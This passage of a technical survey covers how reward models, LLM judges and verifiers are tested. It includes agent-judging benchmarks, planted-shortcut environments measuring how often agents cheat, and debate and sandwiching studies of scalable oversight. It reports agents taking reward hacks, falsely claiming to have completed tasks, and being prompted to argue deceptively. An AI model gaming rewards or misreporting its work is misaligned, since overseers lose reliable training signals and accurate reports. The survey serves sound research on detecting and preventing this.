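| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (judge) | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 4.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, which led RewardBench 2 in 2025, chose the better of two reports only 68% of the time. The strongest judges did much better on pairs, but the 70-billion-parameter reward model beat GPT-4.1 on groups of three and four. The results therefore don't fully support the conclusion of Liu, Zhong and colleagues that judges are superior throughout.

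Two of the judges did better at finding the best of three than the better of two, although choosing between two should be easier. The groups probably differ in some other way that affects difficulty, so scores in different columns aren't comparable. With only 33 groups of four, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have an advantage because a closely related model produced many of the labels.

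The judges often chose unsuitable criteria, and some didn't know enough about recent events to assess a report that depended on them. A judge with a search tool could look up what it doesn't know, but RubricBench found the same problem with criteria in much shorter responses.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues mention benchmarks that extend reward model tests to multiple languages (Gureja and colleagues, 2025) and beyond text (Li and colleagues, 2025). A multilingual benchmark can reuse English pairs and their labels if the translation doesn't fix the mistake in the rejected response or add one to the chosen response. For images, a tester needs new kinds of error, such as a fluent description of an object that isn't in the picture.

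### Judging what a web agent did

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first tests of this kind for agents. It contains 1,302 trajectories from four language models working on 351 web tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating a company's schedules. Six experts labeled the trajectories for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. On a sample that two people labeled independently, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

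The researchers compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and with the original web benchmarks' rules for success. The next table gives each signal's precision and recall in recognizing successful trajectories.

| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
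| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge exceeded 70% precision. If a developer trained an agent to imitate the trajectories that the best judge accepted, about 30% of them would be failures. The rules accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successes. In one case, a user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, and the agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia. The rule rejected the answer because it wasn't exactly "Acadia National Park".

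These errors also change which agent looks best. On WebArena, one of the five web benchmarks in the study, the three ways of judging success gave these success rates.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high and the rules were too strict, yet both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts. Subtracting the judge's average error from every score wouldn't fix its ranking, because it overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8.

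Many false successes came from a judge accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent opened the second item in the first row of a page and wrote that it had opened the one in the second row. A judge that saw no screenshot repeated the claim. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

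Giving a judge more information didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also saw the page's accessibility tree, a text description of the page's structure. At most about 7% of the trajectories it flagged for side effects had any, so a developer who used these flags as penalties would mostly be penalizing harmless behavior.

### Newer tests for computer use

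The newer benchmarks cover desktop and mobile programs as well as websites, and some use more than one label per trajectory. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests reward models on whole trajectories and on single steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates how well the agent worked from whether the user got what they wanted. If the ticket agent does everything right but can't get the ticket because the website requires a password it doesn't have, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. A single label would either penalize good work or count a missing ticket as a success.

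Their benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, has human labels for both. The team also built a verifier whose rubric is written from the task alone, before any model is given a record of what the agent did. For each criterion, the verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots. Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1–8%, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, both older verifiers. The new verifier's judgments match people's about as often as people agree with each other.

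Those numbers are much better than the ones in AgentRewardBench, but they call for some caution. Agreement with human labels guided 32 rounds of revision, so a fresh set of trajectories would be a stronger test. The new verifier also runs on GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models listed for the two older verifiers and may explain part of the improvement.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found that strong judges still accept many failures. Their benchmark has 1,019 trajectories of up to 100 steps from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. The agent succeeded in 43% of them. Three people labeled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers discussed the ones the three disagreed on. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or checked it in the environment.

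Of the 27 judges tested, the best was right on less than 70% of 284 particularly hard trajectories, and the average was 52%. Annotators had disagreed about most of these trajectories, so their labels are probably also the least certain. Still, the judges accepted false claims of success far more often than they rejected real successes, a pattern Lù and colleagues had described a year earlier. During reinforcement learning, this bias could teach an agent to claim success without achieving it.

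Another obstacle, according to Sun and colleagues, is that the judges accurate enough to trust are too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires. They trained two smaller judges that come closest to the accurate ones and cost 30 to 60 times less.

Some training papers now report the reward model's accuracy separately from the policy's success. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reward model to score each step of a desktop agent's work. It scored 86.0% of steps correctly, but its step scores predicted the final outcome only 55.2% of the time. An agent can take many sensible steps and then fail, so a test of step labels can't replace a test of outcomes. Training the reward model alongside the agent and adapting the tasks raised the two figures to 91.3% and 60.4%, and the agent's success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1%. The agent reached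 48.3% with a fixed reward model, so most of its gain didn't depend on improving the reward model.

### Coding agents and the tests that grade them

Coding benchmarks usually run unit tests on an agent's finished program. *AgentLens* (2026) argues that a single pass or fail misses most of what matters in a coding assistant that developers use all day, so it adds written reviews of the agent's whole trajectory. Its scores evaluate the agents but don't show how accurate the reviews are.

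*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests a judge more directly, by having it choose among several attempts at the same coding task. It reports the success rate of a single attempt, the success rate of the attempts the judge chose, and the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose these are 60%, 75% and 80%. The judge has then achieved three quarters of the possible gain, and a perfect judge could add only five points. Without the share of tasks with at least one success, a weak result could mean either that the judge chose badly or that there were no better attempts to choose.

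A judge can also score an unfinished attempt. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), the judge predicts whether the final tests will pass by checking whether the agent has found the relevant code, tested its changes and recovered from unproductive directions. Its scores can all be above or below the true chances of success by the same amount for a given task and stage, because the method compares only attempts at the same task. For example, if two attempts have a 20% and a 50% chance of success, scores of 0.4 and 0.7 give the same comparison.

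The unit tests that all of this treats as the truth are also a supervision signal, and they can be wrong. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve, which Epoch AI describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

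The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because problems that models often fail are the most likely to have tests that reject correct programs. They are also the least likely to have tests that accept wrong programs, and an auditor would have to examine passing solutions to find those. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. This matters most when comparing models, whereas tests that reject correct programs also harm training.

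Tests written by a language model need the same scrutiny, because even a correct test can miss a bug. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' coding experiments, one model writes the tests used to reward another. On one dataset, training raised the share of generated tests that were correct from 27.8% to 78.9%, but their accuracy in telling right programs from wrong ones rose only from 19.6% to 48.5%.

### Environments with planted shortcuts

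Auditors look for flaws that they don't know about. A researcher can also plant a flaw and watch who uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, define an environment as hack-verifiable if its designer has specified a set of shortcuts and a program can detect the use of any of them with certainty. They build one by putting a layer of software between the agent and an ordinary environment. Every action passes through this layer, and each shortcut has a function

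h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the shortcut, and 0 otherwise.

One version adds a simulated file system to text games. For example, a hidden file might contain the answer to a word puzzle, and the software flags any attempt to read it. Other shortcuts are a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees. No judge has to interpret the trajectory. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to tasks in a computer terminal.

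Across 12 language models, agents used a shortcut in 17.2% of trajectories on average. The rate was 34.8% when the shortcut was a bug and 3.8% when it was editing what the opponent saw. Most models used shortcuts more often in harder games, and an explicit ban reduced this but did not eliminate it. Once an agent had used the hidden answer, it nearly always did so again in later games.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematical research, office work and protein design. Each environment has a situation in which a person would expect honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and an action that counts as cheating. For example, in a contest to work out where a photograph was taken from its visual details, the image's metadata mentions a file with the coordinates. The agent cheats only if it tries to read or use that file, not if it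 just notices the mention. Depending on the environment, either a language model or a program labels each trajectory, so some labels are less certain than those of Roth and colleagues.

Overall cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. They also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of its attempts at mathematical research but never looked for the existing fix when repairing software.

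These percentages measure how often an agent takes shortcuts that the designers already knew about, under particular instructions. They don't measure the training signals themselves. In the chess environment, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt, so that the stated goal was to show chess ability with other players instead of to beat the best chess algorithms. A low rate doesn't show that an environment is safe to train in, because, as the researchers stress, it shows only that an agent didn't take the shortcuts they had planted.

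A test of the signal itself would show that the shortcut earns a reward. Roth and colleagues cite one such study, in which another team got near-perfect scores on some major agent benchmarks by hacking alone. A developer can test a training environment the same way, by submitting trajectories that use a known shortcut and checking whether the score goes up. If the reward comes from a judge, the automatic flags can also serve as ground truth for checking whether the judge detected the hack.

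The agent's hacking rate still helps predict how soon training would reinforce the flaw. If an agent takes a shortcut in 17% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will include at least one hack about 78% of the time. If hacks receive a higher reward than the other attempts, GRPO will make them more frequent almost from the start.

### When success and one kind of failure rise together

Developers usually trust a reward if it separates successes from failures and if the policy's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward can pass both checks while teaching a robot to act on the wrong object. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the attempt, often gives nearly the same score when the robot opens the upper drawer instead.

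Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on different rewards.

| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong drawer opened in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record, with 120 attempts per condition. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have approved Robometer.

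Its accuracy on the untrained policy's attempts wouldn't have raised the alarm either. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850, but for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average,

A = λA_wrong + (1 − λ)A_other,

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ is about 0.17, and A_other, the AUROC against the remaining failures, is about 0.91. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

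Luo and colleagues use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which PoEM also uses, to explain why both outcomes became more frequent. If the penalty is strong, so that the policy moves only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over everything it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most attempts achieved very little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower on average than successes.

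Which outcome replaces another depends on the task. In a second task, the robot has to stack a red cube and sometimes stacks a decoy. The untrained policy chooses a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the right cube, and the scores for those two outcomes are the ones to compare. The researchers predicted that training with Robometer would increase decoy stacks in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

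This gives a test that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace.

The test's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, though the researchers made two of them after training. The researchers also used the test's results to repair the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images. The upper drawer then appeared in its starting position, and the untrained policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all its attempts.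 Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies could run on the physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

The formula isn't specific to robots, so a developer could group a language model's failures by type and compare their average rewards in the same way. However, the test would miss any type of failure that the developer hadn't thought to label or that the starting policy never produced. Its prediction is also exact only for small changes to the policy. When Luo and colleagues applied more optimization to a simpler version of the drawer policy, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behavior, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell.

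## How can supervision be tested when the supervisor knows less than the model?

To count a judge's mistakes on the train question, a tester has to know that the train arrives at 16:15. On the hardest tasks, such as checking a long proof or a large change to a program, the people who supply the training signal may be unable to work out the right answer. A vote among annotators can correct occasional mistakes, but it can't make up for knowledge that they all lack.

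Scalable oversight is supervision that keeps working when a model outperforms its supervisors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight, so it is also hard to check whether an oversight method has worked. Another language model could do the checking, but it may have hidden biases, or a stronger model may exploit it. Researchers therefore create situations in which the experimenter knows the answer but the supervisor doesn't.

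### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

In 2021, Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, and doctors would check the advice. The goal is to find a method that non-experts could trust without the experts' check.

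Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and the non-experts could chat with the model but not train it. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialized subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

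| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Their combined vote, weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between individual participants and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Participants with this help did better than either they or the model had done alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Many looked for inconsistencies by asking the model about each option in a new conversation.

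Their confidence was less reliable. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers therefore had maximum confidence. A developer who used these answers as training labels and discarded the less confident ones would have removed only about six wrong labels.

The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This probably didn't teach them much, since their accuracy rose only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. A bigger concern is that Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group who, without help, had scored far above the others and above the model. The design requires non-experts, but the exclusion makes it harder to see when a model's help is useless.

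### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors when a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty. A developer then has to test the helper, but can't do so by counting the errors it reports, because nobody knows how many it missed. The developer can solve this by planting known errors and counting how many the helper finds, as with graders of step-by-step solutions.

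McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the researchers asked these contractors to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the same programs and typically spent 50 minutes on each.

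Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and on naturally occurring bugs they preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. But the model critics reported more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. A critic that lists more problems will catch more planted bugs by luck, so a test has to count false alarms too. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

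McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the response using the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The difference suggests that CriticGPT found real errors, but the 24% covers only responses in which it had reported a problem, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers of problems that weren't there.

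Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain, if both kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted bugs, or 75%, and 15 natural ones. The code then had about 15 / 0.75 = 20 natural bugs, so about five remain. If the reviewer is only half as likely to find a natural bug as a planted one, the code had about 40 natural bugs, and 25 remain. McAleese and colleagues report that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than natural ones, but this is partly because a person had already caught the natural bugs in their study.

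OpenAI's later results are more mixed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor can search a whole software project and run the code. In a test on known problems, it found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Its performance also fell faster on the Codex code when it was given less computation. This matters for supervision because a training signal has to judge the model's own code.

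The test also makes the reviewer look more thorough than it is. It includes only problems that an earlier reviewer model reported and people confirmed, so a bug that both models missed can't lower the score. In everyday use, 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, though some of those changes may have been to code that was already correct.

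### Withholding information from a judge

An experimenter can also create a knowledge gap by hiding something from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY questions with two possible answers, and let the models read the story but not the judge. They compared two ways of helping the judge:

- In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds.
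- In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.

In both, a tool marked which quotations really came from the story. Both had the same total length, so debate didn't give the judge more to read. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
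| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, mainly with best-of-N sampling, the model judge became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. If a debater chooses a misleading quotation, its opponent can supply the missing context, but a consultant has no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge in consultancy. It cites an earlier experiment in which many human judges judged incorrectly because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

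Consultancy is easy to beat, however. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who gets no help is more informative. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on nine tasks, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy overall in each type of task. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the unaided judge, except when the judge was the very weak Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

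In the other six tasks, nothing was hidden from the judge, so any gap came from the judge's weaker knowledge or reasoning. On these tasks, judges did little or no better with debate than unaided. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), the improvement for Gemini Pro 1.0 could be due to chance (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did worse.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a model behaves in training. In consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the model's wrong answers as by its right ones, so rewards from such judges would reinforce the model's mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model's choice was wrong, but they also rejected more right choices.

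### Does honesty earn more than deception?

These results depend on how often the model argues for the truth, which the experimenter decides. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a test should instead measure what the model would gain by being honest. They run the same question twice. In one run the model (the "agent") argues for the right answer, and in the other it argues for the wrong one. The agent score difference is

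ASD = ln p_honest − ln p_deceptive,

where each p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent argued for in that run. A positive value means that honesty earns more, and zero means that it makes no difference. If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a deceptive one with probability 0.6, the ASD is ln(0.8 / 0.6), or 0.29.

The table compares this adviser with two other mechanisms on a single question. In the "full trust" column, the judge always believes the agent. In the debate column, the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 whichever side the agent takes, because an equally able opponent argues the other side.

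| | Full trust | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an honest agent | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief in a deceptive agent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ASD | 0 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Judge's accuracy, agent honest 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge's accuracy, agent honest 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Accuracy can't distinguish full trust from the single adviser, although only the adviser's judge gives the agent a reason to be honest. Accuracy also rises from 50% to 90% in both columns when the agent becomes more honest, even though the supervision hasn't changed. The same problem can arise in practice. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have looked very accurate.

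How much honesty a given ASD produces depends on the strength of optimization. Suppose the agent is honest half the time at first, its reward is ln p, and training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. The odds of honesty are then e^(ASD/β). With β = 1, the agent is honest 50%, 57% and 80% of the time under the three mechanisms. With β = 0.1, the single adviser makes it honest 95% of the time, while full trust leaves it at 50%.

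Strong optimization also makes averages risky to rely on. If a mechanism has an ASD of 2.20 on one question and −0.41 on another, its average is 0.90, a good score. But with β = 0.1, an agent that can tell the questions apart would lie on the second about 98% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future tests also report the worst cases.

Their own experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some with a calculator. It measured the ASD with squared errors instead of logarithms, which limits the score to between −2 and 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, and consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. A single argument without questions, which imitates ordinary training on human feedback, scored 1.23.

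The researchers also calculated what the agent would gain from honesty if the judge ignored the agent and relied only on its own opinion. The result was 1.24, so most of debate's score came from questions the judge could already answer. Debate added less than 0.2 to that baseline, and consultancy scored far below it. With one judge and 100 easy problems, the experiment is better as a demonstration of the measure than as evidence for the value of debate. The deceptive agents were also ordinary models told to argue for a wrong answer, and a model that had learned to deceive might be better at it.

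### Does an artificial gap predict a real one?

A test that hides information from the judge can show that a method delivers missing evidence, but not that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its ability. Suppose the judge doesn't know that the train journey takes 95 minutes. A debater can quote the timetable, and the judge can do the sum. But if the judge has every number and can't convert minutes into hours, quoting the timetable doesn't help. The debater would have to break the calculation into steps simple enough for the judge to check, and its opponent might present an equally plausible set of steps.

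Kenton and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate over an unaided judge disappeared when nothing was hidden from the judge, which supports this objection. They suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so the model judges in the study may have been unusually bad at judging debates, and people or specially trained judges might do better.

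The newest evidence partly supports them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, used both non-experts and weaker models as judges, and didn't rely on hidden information alone. If the result in its title holds up, weak models are poor substitutes for human judges, and experiments that use them may underestimate debate.

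*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to weak judges. In its setup, the judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as the reward label. This differs from choosing between two debaters, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The paper also summarizes work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger. A good result with today's models may therefore overstate how well a method will work on the next generation.

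Experiments on persuasion give another reason for caution. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their initial answers. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. This suggests that a single adviser gains least from honesty when the supervisor knows least, which is when supervision needs to reward honesty.

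Laboratory judges may also have an advantage over real supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that an ideal judge starts without an opinion and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favors, while a real supervisor often has an opinion and sees the model's answer first. The paper therefore studies non-experts who see the model's output. It uses a setup where always trusting the model gives low accuracy, so that full trust can't be mistaken for good supervision.

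Sandwiching comes closer to a real gap because its non-experts can lack skill as well as information, but it still needs a task that experts can grade. A developer can make the extrapolation less risky by testing several sizes of gap and checking whether honesty's advantage shrinks as the gap widens. The main debate experiments by Khan, Kenton and their colleagues also prompted existing models to argue rather than training them on the judge's verdicts, so they can't show whether training would make the debaters more truthful or teach them arguments whose flaws this particular judge can't detect.

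## How do practitioners build an evaluation set for their own task?

Most developers have to build their own test set because no shared benchmark contains their task. Someone at their company can check the model's work, so they don't face the problem of supervising a model that knows more than they do.

Suppose a rail company wants to use GRPO to further train a language model that drafts replies to customers' emails. A judge would read each draft together with the company's rules and either accept it, for a reward of 1, or reject it, for a reward of 0. One customer, whose train arrived 95 minutes late, asks what refund she is due. Under the rules, customers delayed by more than an hour get a full refund, so a draft that offers half is wrong even if its tone is kind.

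### Start with the decision

The company has to choose between its current judge and a more expensive one. Before collecting any data, it decides that a gain of three points in accuracy would justify the price. It also decides not to train on a judge that accepts more than 5% of the drafts that promise the wrong refund. These two numbers determine how many emails the company needs and which mistakes its experts have to label separately. Fixing them in advance also stops the team from adjusting the standard to suit the results.

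The evaluation also depends on how the company plans to use the judge. If it only wanted to send the best of eight drafts, it would measure how often the judge picked an acceptable one. For GRPO, it also has to check that the judge's verdicts differ between drafts for the same email, since identical rewards provide no training signal.

### Collect real emails and the policy's own drafts

The emails should be a random sample of what customers actually send. A sample of complaints would overstate how often the policy fails, and emails the team invents would probably be clearer than real ones. Frick and colleagues took a similar approach to the human votes in PPE, drawing 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that each model appeared equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and took the benchmark's pairs from the rest. If some rare emails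 matter a lot, such as those from stranded passengers, the company can collect extra ones and report their results separately.

The policy the company plans to train should then write several drafts for each email, with the same settings as in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that more responses per prompt make a test somewhat more predictive. The policy's own responses didn't consistently help in that study, but they take little effort to produce and contain the mistakes that the judge will have to catch.

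### Turning a checkable task into a reward test

A program can grade some of the drafts. The company's records contain the length of each delay and the price of each ticket, so a program can calculate the refund and compare it with the amount in the draft. For tasks like this, the company can copy the procedure that Frick and colleagues used to build the part of PPE based on correct answers:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from a benchmark whose answers a program can check, or use all of them if there are fewer.
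2. Have one model write 32 responses to each prompt.
3. Grade every response with the benchmark's own check, such as unit tests.
4. Discard prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are correct. With 32 responses, this keeps prompts with 4 to 28 correct ones.
5. Draw 128 of the remaining prompts at random.
6. Repeat the procedure with other models, drawing new prompts for each.

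Frick and colleagues used four models and five benchmarks, which gave 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. They relaxed the limits in step 4 for benchmarks with few suitable prompts. To score a reward model, they calculate how often the response it scores highest is correct as the number of responses rises from 1 to 32. Judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once, so each prompt also has five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

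The filter removes prompts that have no right choice and prompts where almost any choice is right. It also removes lucky guesses, such as a correct multiple-choice answer with nonsensical reasoning. But the remaining prompts aren't typical of the task, and the filter discards some that matter in training. If every draft in a GRPO group gets an email wrong and the judge accepts one, training pushes the policy toward that draft's mistake. The company should keep a sample of the emails that the policy nearly always gets wrong and measure how often the judge accepts the policy's drafts for them.

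Testing a trivial rule can reveal faults in the test set. Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer response. It is right on only 31% of the programming pairs, so a rule that preferred the shorter program would be right on about 69%, more often than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in their comparison. If a rule like this does well on the company's emails, a judge could get a good score without checking any refunds.

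### Let the experts revise their criteria

The company needs experienced support staff to label whether each draft answers the customer's question and whether it promises something the company can't deliver, because no program can decide either. Two people need to label some of the drafts independently so that the company can measure their agreement. People often change their criteria once they start grading, so criteria written in advance may need revising.

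Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with nine people who had built products with language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several automatic checks for each, and keeps the checks that best match the user's own grades. The usual task was to review a model's attempts to extract the names of well-known people, places and organizations from 100 tweets.

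Participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. The researchers call these changes criteria drift. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

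Participants had mixed views of whether the final checks matched their grades, with an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. All nine were experts, but most worked on a task they hadn't chosen, for at most 40 minutes, so some of the drift may have come from unfamiliarity. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because the criteria depended on the outputs participants happened to see, but they didn't test this.

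The rail company can allow for drift by having its experts grade a few dozen drafts before they settle the criteria. One participant who had skipped this step said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The experts can then discard those first grades, write down the rules they ended up with, and label the test set. If they change a rule later, they should relabel every draft it affects. Relabeling only the drafts where their labels differ from the judge's would inflate the judge's score, because they would never correct a wrong label that matched the judge's.

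### Tune the judge on different emails

Small changes to a judge's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. In Frick and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 was right on an average of 68% of pairs with one set of instructions and 59% with another. The company will therefore want to try many versions, and it needs labeled drafts to compare them.

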